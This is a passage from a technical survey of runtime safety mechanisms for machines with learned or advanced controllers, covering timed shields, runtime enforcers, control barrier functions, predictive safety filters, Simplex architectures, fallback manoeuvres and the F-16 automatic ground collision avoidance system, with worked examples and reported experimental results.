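Their example is a light switch with one clock, x. Once someone has switched the light on, it must stay on for 1 to 5 time units. While it is off, it must blink at least once every 3 time units. With the light on, a pre-shield offers these choices:

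| Clock x | Permitted choices |
|---|---|
| below 1 | wait |
| from 1 to just below 5 | wait or switch off |
| 5 | switch off now |

The post-shield only copies the planner's outputs until x = 5. At that point the system is still in the winning region, but any delay would take it out, so the shield can't wait for the planner and switches the light off itself. Bloem and colleagues call this a *last-chance action*. If the planner makes a mistake, such as switching off at 0.4, the shield takes full control and may choose any safe output at any time.

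To build a post-shield, the researchers combine three automata. One checks the planner's outputs, another checks the shield's outputs, and the third lists what the shield may do before a fault, after a fault and at the last chance. A program that solves timed games then finds a strategy under which the shield's outputs never break the rule.

The result has two proven properties. *Correctness* means that the combined system satisfies the rule, whatever the planner does. *No unnecessary deviation* means that the shield doesn't alter the outputs of a planner that behaves correctly, except possibly at the last moment to act. For example, the shield may take over from a planner that would have switched the light off at exactly 5, because it can't detect that the planner was about to act. A timed pre-shield has matching properties because its list contains every safe output and no unsafe one.

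### Returning control to the planner

After a fault, the shield may no longer be able to determine the planner's state. Suppose the light is off and the clock restarts at every blink. Two time units after a blink, the switch sends a faulty signal and wrongly resets its own clock. The rule requires a blink by time 3, so the shield blinks then, but the reset has delayed the switch's next blink until time 5. When the switch blinks at 5, the shield blinks too, so both clocks restart together and the shield can go back to copying the switch.

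The shield observes only outputs, so it must infer the state of the switch. It runs several *fault models*, which are copies of the rule that each contain one possible error, such as a wrong mode, a mistaken reset, a missed reset or two swapped clocks. The shield discards any model that the switch's behaviour contradicts. In the example, a model without the mistaken reset predicts a blink by time 3, so the missing blink rules it out. Control returns once all remaining models have the same mode and clock values as the shield.

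Bloem and colleagues show how to build shields that guarantee recovery, either eventually or within a fixed time. The guarantee holds for a single temporary fault that one of the fault models covers. For some rules, no such shield exists. For example, if a fault changes a clock that the system never resets, the difference never disappears. Covering every possible fault of one type can take an exponential number of models.

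Assuming a single temporary fault is reasonable for a brief electrical disturbance, but less so for a learned planner, which may repeat a mistake whenever the same situation recurs. Repeated mistakes can't make the shielded system unsafe, because correctness holds for any planner, but they can keep the planner from regaining control.

### Shielding a platoon of cars

Bloem and colleagues tested their post-shields in a simulated platoon, where a learned controller set the accelerations of the cars behind a leader. Each car could drive at up to 20 m/s and accelerate at −2, 0 or 2 m/s² in each time unit. The controller received rewards for keeping the cars close together and a penalty if a gap shrank to 5 m or grew beyond 200 m. A run ended after 2,000 time units or at a crash.

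| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Average reward without a shield | Average reward, shield added after training | Average reward, shield also used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No shielded run ended in a crash. The unshielded controller crashed in 98% of the runs with ten cars, assuming 1,000 runs per case. The paper gives the number of runs per case as both 1,000 and 10,000, but its average times before a crash are consistent only with 1,000.

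The effect on rewards varied widely. With ten cars, the shield more than tripled the reward, since runs no longer ended early. With four cars, it prevented 13 crashes but lowered the reward by 36%.

The unshielded controller could take risks because the leader chose its accelerations at random. Stopping from 20 m/s takes ten time units of continuous braking, and the chance of ten such choices in a row is 1 in 59,049. The shield has to keep a gap that would be safe even if the leader braked for that long. This dangerous case is so rare that it didn't come up in the crash-free runs with six cars, so those runs don't show that the unshielded controller was safe.

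Controllers that trained with the shield earned less reward in every case than those given it after training. The researchers call for more experiments on this. They trained a separate controller for each number of cars, so platoon length may explain little of the difference between rows.

### Rules that no enforcer can enforce

Shields belong to the wider field of *runtime enforcement*, which studies how a component can make another program obey a rule by changing that program's events. The component, called an enforcer, may suppress, delay, insert or edit events.

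Suppression alone is enough to enforce some rules. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a server that must answer each request before it accepts another. The enforcer drops any request that comes too early. The paper proves that suppression can enforce a whole class of safety rules. But a brake controller has to send a command in every cycle, so its enforcer can't just drop bad commands.

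*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) presents enforcers for programs that run in cycles. These enforcers only edit events and must meet five requirements.

- Soundness: everything the enforcer releases obeys the rule.
- Transparency: an event that obeys the rule passes through unchanged.
- Instantaneity: every event gets an immediate answer, so the enforcer can't delay, drop or add any.
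- Monotonicity: the enforcer can't take back what it has released.
- Causality: in each cycle, the enforcer checks the input, runs the program on it, and only then checks the output.

For some safety rules, no enforcer can meet these requirements. In an example from Pinisetty and colleagues, the rule permits any event in the first cycle but none in the second. Instantaneity requires the enforcer to output an event in the second cycle, but any event would violate the rule.

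A rule can also be impossible to enforce because it depends on the future. Suppose a barrier must be open in one cycle if and only if a vehicle arrives in the next. The enforcer must set the barrier before receiving the next input. If it opens the barrier, a vehicle might not arrive, and if it keeps the barrier closed, one might. No enforcer that controls only the barrier can guarantee this rule.

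Pinisetty and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable exactly when every permitted state has at least one event that leads to another permitted state. They can sometimes repair a rule that fails this test by repeatedly removing its dead ends, as in the wall example. If this removes the starting state, no enforcer exists. Without the repair, transparency would require the enforcer to pass on an event that is harmless now but leads to a dead end.

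Their condition assumes that the enforcer can edit inputs as well as outputs. In the barrier example, it could keep the barrier closed and delete the signal that a vehicle has arrived. The recorded events would then satisfy the rule while a real vehicle stood at a closed barrier. Enforcing a rule about the physical world therefore requires the stricter condition from the game, that a safe output exists for every input that may occur.

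Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* that inputs are harder to control than outputs because the environment determines what arrives. An enforcer can close an input channel or supply a default value, but it may still be unable to prevent a bad value from causing a violation.

Editing outputs takes little time when the rules are small. On a 1 GHz embedded processor, the enforcers of Pinisetty and colleagues added an average of 0.1 to 1.1 microseconds per cycle, increasing running time by 12% to 39%. In the largest test, which connected a pacemaker to a model of a faulty heart, the enforcer prevented simultaneous signals to both chambers and raised the average cycle time from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds.

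### Keeping a safe distance between clock ticks

Timed automata can measure how long a car has been accelerating, but not how far it is from the car ahead, because that distance changes at a varying rate. *Hybrid automata* add variables that follow differential equations. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) use them in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* for an enforcer that can suppress, delay and insert commands, including between clock ticks.

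The case study is a faulty adaptive cruise control. The car starts at 10 m/s, 95 m behind another car that keeps a constant 13.9 m/s, and the distance must stay above 10 m. The controller sends one command per second, which may be to continue as before. Without correction, its commands eventually bring the car closer than 10 m.

The enforcer's automaton has separate modes for accelerating, cruising and slowing down. In this run, the car may accelerate only above 100 m and must slow down below 70 m.

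| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Controller's command | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.89 | accelerate | holds the command back |
| 1.29 | 100.02 | none | releases the delayed command |
| 2 | 100.56 | accelerate | passes it on |
| 3 | 104.74 | accelerate | passes it on |
| 5.22 | 99.98 | none | inserts "cruise" |
| 6 | 95.64 | cruise | passes it on |
| 9 | 79.17 | accelerate | suppresses it |
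| 10.67 | 69.99 | none | inserts "decelerate" |

The enforcer delays the command at 1 second because the distance is still slightly too short. The car ahead is pulling away at 3.9 m/s, so the distance reaches 100 m at 1.29 seconds. By 5.22 seconds the controlled car has sped up to 19.4 m/s and the distance falls below 100 m again. The next command isn't due until 6 seconds, so the enforcer inserts its own. An enforcer that acts only at ticks would have let the car accelerate for another 0.78 seconds.

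At 15 seconds the distance is 55.6 m and the car is 1.2 m/s faster than the one ahead. If it continues to slow down at the same rate, the gap stops shrinking at about 55 m, far above the required 10 m. The enforcer is therefore much more cautious than the rule requires. At 1 second it held back an accelerate command although the car was slower than the one ahead, and the paper's formula for a safe speed gives about 35 m/s at that distance. Sarwar and colleagues prove transparency for the thresholds in the automaton, not for the 10 m rule they are based on.

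Their condition for an enforceable rule also looks only one action ahead, requiring that from every permitted state, some action leads to another permitted state. If an automaton's only limit is the 10 m rule, a state in which a car is doing 30 m/s just 11 m behind the same leader passes this test, because the distance is still above 10 m right after the car starts to brake. But even braking at 6 m/s², the car would close about 22 m on the leader before matching its speed, so the two would collide. Shield synthesis removes such states by working backwards from the violation. The case study instead uses wide thresholds to exclude them.

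The enforcer averaged 4.67 ms per event on a laptop processor. That is less than half a percent of the one-second cycle, but it would almost fill the 5 ms period of Blanco and colleagues' scheduler. The average comes from a single run, and the paper reports no worst-case time. The case study also assumes that the car ahead never brakes, whereas the platoon shields had to allow for braking at any moment.

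The method has to calculate in advance when the system will reach a limit, so Sarwar and colleagues restrict it to classes of hybrid automata for which such problems are solvable.

### Limits on acceleration and jerk

A shield that only prevents collisions may stop a car so abruptly that it injures the passengers. Cano and colleagues build shields that also limit speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and higher derivatives. With positions s at whole time steps, they define

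speed = s(t) − s(t−1),

acceleration = s(t) − 2s(t−1) + s(t−2),

jerk = s(t) − 3s(t−1) + 3s(t−2) − s(t−3).

In their model, the controller chooses how far the car moves in each step. A car that has just moved 5 cells could stop in the next step if it only had to avoid collisions. But if its speed can drop by at most 2 per step, it has to move at least 3 more cells and then 1 before it can stop. With fewer than 4 free cells ahead, the car can't avoid a collision within that limit, even though its current position is still safe.

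To check the next position against a speed limit, the shield needs only the current position. For an acceleration limit it also needs the previous position, and for a jerk limit it needs the previous two. The researchers prove that a shield limiting the kth derivative needs to store only k positions, including the current one, and that fewer aren't always enough.

This memory makes synthesis computationally demanding. In the worst case, each further derivative multiplies the work by the number of possible positions. The researchers therefore solve the limits in order. They first find the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then examine only those positions when they add speed, and repeat the process for each further derivative.

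On a grid of 540 by 120 cells with limits up to the fourth derivative, solving the limits in order took 24 seconds and used 883 MB on a laptop, while solving them all at once exceeded the 60-second time limit. With a faster car and slightly looser limits, both methods ran out of time. Solving in order brought little or no benefit when the limits on lower derivatives removed no states.

All this happens offline, but the finished shield must also fit in the vehicle's memory. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that represents the shield as a decision tree instead of a plain table, then makes the tree more compact without changing which outputs it permits.

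In simulations by Cano and colleagues, vehicles with higher-order shields avoided high speeds and sharp turns, while those with fewer limits went faster and tended to finish sooner.

### Effects on learning and task success

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018 and found that removing unsafe choices could speed up learning, unlike in the later platoon experiment. Work from 2025 and 2026 partly explains when shields help or hinder.

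A shield can help an agent learn when the shield's rule favors actions that lead towards the goal. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents that controlled a mine pump. Agents whose shield strictly required the pump to run after high water learned much faster than the others. In the video game Seaquest, every agent that trained with a shield learned faster and scored higher than the unshielded one, even when the shield was poorly chosen.

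Shields can also make up for a shortage of data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that learn from stored records instead of new trials. With small datasets, shielded methods did better than unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst cases. With enough data, the two performed similarly, so the shield did not prevent near-optimal behaviour in these tests. In the largest test, based on the game Pacman, the average over the worst 1% of shielded results was better than the overall average without a shield.

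A shield that changes during training can disrupt what the agent has learned. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns its model of the environment as the agent trains. In three of the test environments, updates to the shield temporarily lowered the agent's reward. In the example the paper describes, the reward recovered as the agent adapted. Some versions reached the goal only along a few narrow paths. The paper concludes that the agent also needs to explore states the shield doesn't allow, which is hard to do safely outside a simulator.

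*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most post-shields intervene only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action, and may then force it into a safe but poor one. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compared two shield designs for multiple agents that each see only part of their surroundings. The better design prevented all collisions while the agents still reached many of their targets.

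In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a neural network to fly a simulated drone through forests and added a shield that adjusts the network's velocity commands. The drone's camera covers only 73 degrees, so the shield remembers obstacles for 15 seconds. The shield greatly increased task success, but it doesn't solve a game in advance and gives no formal guarantee.

| Outcome in 180 missions | Without the shield (%) | With the shield (%) |
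|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.1 | 52.2 |
| Crash | 72.2 | 22.2 |
| Time ran out | 2.8 | 23.3 |

With the shield, the success rate rose by at least 30 percentage points for all six trained versions of the network, at average speeds of only 1.2 to 1.4 m/s. In a pilot test of an early version of the shield, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was steering, mostly into obstacles beside or behind the camera. The later version limits movement outside the camera's view and backs the drone away along the path it has already flown. This avoids many crashes, but far more missions run out of time before the drone reaches its goal.

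## How are unsafe movements corrected, and what takes over when they cannot be?

A shield chooses from a finite list of outputs, but many machines take commands that can have any value in a range, such as a speed, a steering angle or a motor torque. For these machines, engineers use a safety filter, which passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the closest safe command.

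### The closest safe command

Suppose a cart runs along a rail and must not pass the 10-metre mark. The planner sets the cart's speed u directly. Engineers describe the safe set (all states that break no safety rule) with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Here h = 10 − x, where x is the cart's position in metres.

A filter could ignore the cart until it reaches the mark and only then forbid forward movement. In theory this is enough. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when h never decreases at the edge. In practice the cart would arrive at full speed and have to stop dead. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present a condition that applies throughout the set and slows the cart earlier. In its simplest form it is

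dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

If some command can satisfy this condition in every state, h is a *control barrier function*. The rate constant α determines how quickly the cart may use up the remaining distance. In each control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_p)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where u_p is the planner's command.

For the cart, dh/dt = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(10 − x). At 8 metres, with α = 1 per second, the highest permitted speed is 2 m/s. If the planner proposes 5 m/s, the filter sends 2 m/s instead, but it leaves a proposal of 1.5 m/s unchanged. The limit falls to 1 m/s at 9 metres and 0.1 m/s at 9.9 metres, so the cart approaches the mark without reaching it. If something pushes the cart to 11 metres, h is −1 and the condition requires a speed of −1 m/s or less, which brings the cart back. Ames and colleagues prove that, for a broad class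 of systems, the filtered system stays in the safe set and returns towards it if a disturbance pushes it out.

A larger α makes the filter less cautious. With α = 2, the cart may travel at 4 m/s at the 8-metre mark. But the computer holds each command until the next clock tick, which limits how large α can be. In a cycle of Δ seconds, a cart at its speed limit covers a fraction αΔ of the remaining distance, so αΔ must not exceed 1. With α = 1 and a new command every 1.5 seconds, the cart would travel 3 metres from the 8-metre mark, ending at 11 metres.

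A robot with several motors and many limits needs the same calculation in more dimensions. For the systems that Ames and colleagues consider, each limit is linear in the commands, so the calculation is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

### Safe but already lost

Real carts can't change speed instantly, so suppose the planner now chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s². A cart at 8 metres moving at 3 m/s is still in the safe set, but it needs 3²/2 = 4.5 metres to stop and has only 2, so no controller can keep it from passing the mark.

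The validator therefore has to keep the machine in a smaller region, the recoverable set, much as a shield keeps a system in its winning region. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define it for a particular fallback and a time T. A state belongs to the recoverable set if the fallback, starting from that state, keeps the machine in the safe set for T seconds and then has it in an end set, where it can stay safely for good. For the cart, the fallback is full braking and the end set contains every standstill at or before 10 metres. A cart moving forward at speed v is recoverable if

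v² ≤ 2(10 − x),

which allows at most 2 m/s at 8 metres. If the fallback braked at only 0.5 m/s², the limit would be 1.41 m/s. A weak fallback therefore forces the validator to intervene earlier, even if the planner is good. (Many papers call the recoverable set the "safe set", which makes their claims easy to misread.)

The barrier condition from the first example can fail here. At 8 metres and 2 m/s, the cart just satisfies the old speed limit, v ≤ 10 − x, and full braking would stop it at the mark. But to stay within the speed limit as it approaches the mark, the cart would have to brake at 2 m/s², twice what its brakes can do. The optimisation therefore has no solution, even though full braking would be safe. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between safety conditions and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in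 Linear Systems*. For linear systems, they calculate in advance the region in which the filter always has a solution.

One remedy for the cart is to build the barrier function from its stopping distance, as h = 2(10 − x) − v². This function is zero exactly at the edge of the recoverable set for a cart moving forward. For an aircraft or a legged robot, engineers may not be able to write down such a formula. The validator can instead simulate the fallback from the current state and check where it leads. Hobbs and colleagues explain that working out a large recoverable set offline saves time during operation but becomes intractable for complex machines, while a simulation is usually feasible but its errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. Engineers can combine the approaches by calculating a modest end set offline and simulating only the path to it.

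A filter built on a precomputed set also tends to do nothing until the machine reaches the set's edge, and then intervene abruptly. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn such a set into a barrier function by measuring how far the set would have to shrink or grow for its edge to pass through the current state. A single parameter then determines how early and how strongly the filter intervenes.

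### Searching for a way out

A *predictive safety filter* doesn't need a formula for the recoverable set, or even a fixed fallback manoeuvre. In every cycle it searches for a complete escape plan that begins with a command as close as possible to the planner's. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set up the search as follows:

minimise |u₀ − u_p| over all command sequences u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1)

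subject to two requirements. Every predicted state and command must stay within its limits, and the last state must lie in the end set.

Take a cart at 5 metres doing 2 m/s, with one command per second and a plan of four commands that must end at a standstill. The planner proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s². The cart would then reach 7.5 metres at 3 m/s and need another 4.5 metres to stop, so it would end at 12. The filter finds that 1/3 m/s² is the largest acceleration that still leaves a way out:

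| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Planned acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | +1/3 |
| 1 | 7.17 | 2.33 | −1 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 1.33 | −1 |
| 3 | 9.83 | 0.33 | −1/3 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 0.00 | – |

The filter sends only the first command. A second later, it repeats the search with the planner's next proposal. If it finds no full-length plan, it searches for a shorter one. The rest of the old plan already meets the requirements of this shorter search, so the filter always has a command to send if the model is accurate. If the machine reaches the end set without a new plan, a controller designed for that set takes over.

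The filter's prediction is only as accurate as its model. Wabersich and Zeilinger let the filter learn the model from data and surround the predicted path with a tube, which contains the true path with a user-chosen probability. The tube widens with time, and the filter tightens the limits by the tube's width. They tested the filter in simulation on the task of learning to swing a pendulum upright without overshooting, starting with only a little data from near the pendulum's lowest point.

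Small model errors can still cause a failure. If a gust of wind moves the cart to 10.05 metres, no plan can satisfy x ≤ 10, because the first state already breaks the rule. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation for this case. It permits violations at a penalty, so it always has a solution and the machine always receives a command. It steers the machine back to states from which the ordinary filter works, though the machine may be outside its limits during this recovery.

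### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture switches control of the whole machine to a different controller instead of adjusting commands. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its parts. An advanced controller, called the planner in this report, normally drives the machine. A simpler baseline controller is the fallback, and a decision module is the validator. Engineers have to certify the fallback and the validator in advance, but not the planner.

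The switching rule lets the planner keep control only if every state it could reach before the next decision is safe, and every state it could reach at that decision is recoverable. Suppose the validator checks the cart every half second, and the cart is moving at 2 m/s. If the planner accelerates at full power until the next check, the cart travels 1.125 metres and reaches 2.5 m/s, after which it needs another 3.125 metres to stop. The total is 4.25 metres, compared with 2 metres if the cart braked immediately, so the fallback has to take over at 5.75 metres.

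Much of this caution comes from assuming that the planner will issue the worst possible command. A validator that receives the command before deciding can test it instead. If the cart is at 6 metres and the command is to hold 2 m/s for half a second, the cart will reach 7 metres and can still stop by 9 metres, so the validator can accept the command.

Engineers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an *unlatched* system, control returns as soon as the danger condition ends. The planner may then steer straight back towards the limit, so the two controllers alternate rapidly. This wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. A *latched* system keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as completing the manoeuvre or a human resetting the computer.

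Machines with several controllers may need to switch more than one of them to a fallback at once. Phan and colleagues built a control system for a small rover and proved that the rover never runs out of power. When the battery is low, the fallback for mission planning sends the rover to the last power station it visited. If the rover has used 40 units of energy since then, it has to turn back while it still has 40 units plus a margin for the next decision period. This assumes that the return trip uses no more energy than the outward one. The advanced navigation controller may choose a longer route, and only the navigation fallback guarantees that the assumption holds, so mission planning and navigation have to switch together.

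Simplex remains a standard proposal for newer kinds of planner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for vehicles and robots that use large vision and language models, as a layer with a verified safe controller and a monitor that can switch to it.

### Checking each plan together with its backup

For some machines, a certified fallback is hard to build. A fallback controller that coordinates a dozen robots, for example, may itself depend on a large optimisation or a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback controller beforehand by using a validator that checks each backup plan just before it might be needed.

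1. The planner proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards.
3. The validator simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the plan only if every state on the way is safe and the machine can repeat the last command forever without danger.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
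5. The machine executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

In the next table, the cart's planner always proposes zero acceleration, which keeps the current speed. The backup controller adds full braking until the cart stops, followed by zero acceleration.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | New plan would stop at (m) | Decision | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
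| 0 | 5 | 2 | 9 | accept | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 11 | keep old plan | −1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1 | 10 | accept | 0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 1 | 11 | keep old plan | −1 |

The cart then stops at 10 metres. The planner lost control at 1 second and regained it at 2 seconds, because every new plan gets the same test regardless of what happened before.

The safety proof is by induction. The validator starts with a plan that is safe forever, such as standing still. At each step, it either keeps its current plan or replaces it with another that has passed the check, then executes the first command. The rest of a permanently safe plan is still permanently safe from the state that follows, so the validator again holds a safe plan. Every state is therefore safe, even if the planner and the backup controller both produce nonsense. The proof requires a correct validator and a model that covers the machine's real behaviour.

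A validator that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It guarantees that the planner keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a way to safety, the backup controller always finds one, and the validator accepts every permanently safe plan. A real backup controller will sometimes fail to find an existing way to safety, and each time the machine makes an unnecessary detour.

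The researchers first tested the method on simulated robots that started on a circle 10 units in radius and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With seven robots, two paths crossed in the plan that the backup controller produced at the eleventh step. The validator rejected that plan, and the previous one took the robots safely out of the circle. With 12 robots, the validator rejected ten plans, but all the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

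The aircraft test was harder. Its backup controller consisted of neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Developers had tested ACAS Xu mostly on pairs of aircraft, but Mehmood's team used it for groups of simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The validator enforced a separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 metres).

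| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone (ft) | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced much wider detours than necessary. With 15, the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The margin in the last row is just half a foot because the validator intervenes only when a plan would break the limit. The limit itself must therefore include any allowance for wind or model error. The allowance here was generous, since aviation defines a near mid-air collision as aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other. The validator's speed is a greater concern. On a laptop, the program simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, checking a 30-second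 plan would take about 8 seconds, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. A late check wouldn't cause a crash, since the stored plan would continue, but the aircraft would follow old plans for much of the flight.

### Planning an escape on the road

A driverless car can't predict for certain what the people around it will do, so *fail-safe planning* computes two paths that begin the same way. The intended path is based on what other drivers are most likely to do. The fail-safe path branches off from it and must be safe even if they do something drastic. Mehmood and colleagues describe one such framework, which calculates everywhere other vehicles could reach. If the car has no new pair of paths when it reaches the branching point, it takes the fail-safe one.

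Suppose a car follows a truck and both are doing 20 m/s. A gap of 10 metres is enough if the truck keeps its speed, but the truck may brake at 8 m/s² and stop within 25 metres. If the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 43.3 metres to stop. A fail-safe path exists only if the gap is at least 18.3 metres, so the validator has to reject any intended path that would reduce the gap below that.

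*Trajectory repair* keeps the usable part of a faulty path. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has a planned path that runs into a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds. The repair can keep the path up to some point before that and replace the rest. On a wet road that allows 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, which leaves half a second to start braking. Like the local schedule repairs described earlier, trajectory repair changes less than replanning from scratch, but it fails if the fault begins too close to the car.

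How often a validator interferes depends on when it assumes the fallback will begin. Kim and colleagues compared three methods in simulation:

- A backup barrier filter keeps the vehicle in states from which the fallback could start immediately, and adjusts each command accordingly.
- *Model predictive shielding* tests whether the vehicle could follow the planner for one more cycle and then switch to the fallback.
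- *Gatekeeper* tries many switching times and looks for the latest one that works.

Gatekeeper accepts every command that model predictive shielding accepts, because the switching times it tries include one cycle. It also accepts commands when the fallback is unavailable now but will be available later.

In one test, a robot had to cross a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to move into a pocket at the side. In the other, a car kept to a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the fallback was to move to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

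| Method | Corridor: planner in control (%) | Corridor: goal reached | Motorway: planner in control (%) | Motorway: average computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier filter | 28.8 | no | 60.8 | 27.90 |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3 | no | 67.5 | 2.64 |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5 | yes | 100 | 3.63 |

In the corridor, the first two methods sent the robot back to its pocket every time the obstacle approached, so the robot never reached its destination. On the motorway, they made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear.

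These are averages of five runs with different starting states, and the motorway runs all used the same arrangement of obstacles. Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on good predictions. On the motorway, it looked up to six seconds ahead and then simulated a three-second fallback, so it needed predictions of the other vehicle's position for up to nine seconds. A real driver can change lanes in that time. A validator that allowed for everything the driver might do would have to accept fewer of the long plans, which would reduce its advantage.

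### Choosing a fallback

All these methods rely on the machine having somewhere safe to go. The options differ widely between machines.

| Fallback | Suitable machines | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | cars, ground robots | room to brake and a safe place to stand | may block others |
| Hold a pattern | aircraft, spacecraft | free space around the pattern | fuel may run out |
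| Retreat | rovers, slow drones | a known way back and enough energy | something may have moved into the way |
| Replan | machines that are already safe for now | time to compute | may fail again |
| Call a human | machines that can wait | a connection and an attentive operator | slow |

Stopping is the simplest fallback to check, because a machine at rest usually stays where it is. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car steer to the side of the road first, since stopping in a traffic lane isn't safe for long. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it can fly in circles that don't cross those of other aircraft. For spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues describe ellipses on which, in their model, one craft can circle another indefinitely without using fuel.

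Replanning and calling a human can't stand alone, since the machine has to remain safe while it waits. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, therefore arrange their fallbacks as a ladder. In normal operation, a planner proposes up to 16 short movements, a learned model ranks them, and a deterministic shield removes those that fail any of eight checks. If none remain, the robot works through four steps until one succeeds:

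1. Brake to a stop.
2. Reverse along the recorded path to the last state in which some movement was permitted.
3. Ask the planner for more proposals over a shorter time.
4. Ask a human to take over by remote control.

One of the shield's eight checks makes the first step possible by permitting a movement only if the robot can still perform its certified braking manoeuvre afterwards.

The researchers tested the system in a simulator with 600 runs for each version.

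| Version | Task completed (%) | Collision (%) | Robot stuck (%) | Human needed (%) | Fallback used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 54 | 18 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| Check for immediate collisions only | 53 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| Full shield | 55 | 4 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Full shield and learned ranking | 62 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 |

The full shield prevented most collisions but left more robots stuck. The learned ranking more than made up for this by choosing better among the permitted movements. The ranking can't weaken the shield, which has final control over movement and runs in 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer. Even so, 3% of the runs included a collision. The guarantee covers only hazards in the robot's model. Zhong and colleagues say it misses, for example, transparent obstacles and people who step into the way after the check.

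Their ladder begins with a stop, so everything after it can take time. An aircraft can't use that order.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The automatic ground collision avoidance system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016 has one fallback manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. It takes over when the path touches the buffered terrain and returns control once the aircraft is clear. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance than an optimal escape computed for each situation, and it matches what pilots learn in training, which helped them trust it.

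The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. This order proved critical for acceptance, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do that, leaving them with no protection.

To find out when an intervention is unnecessary, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers concluded that an intervention is acceptable if the pilot has less than 1.5 seconds left to start a recovery that avoids the ground. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet of height. Pilots who fly low on purpose can select a mode with smaller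 buffers, which gives less protection.

The rule about doing no harm exists because the fallback itself can be dangerous. If the navigation sensors fail, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and doesn't intervene if that equipment fails. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery at any time.

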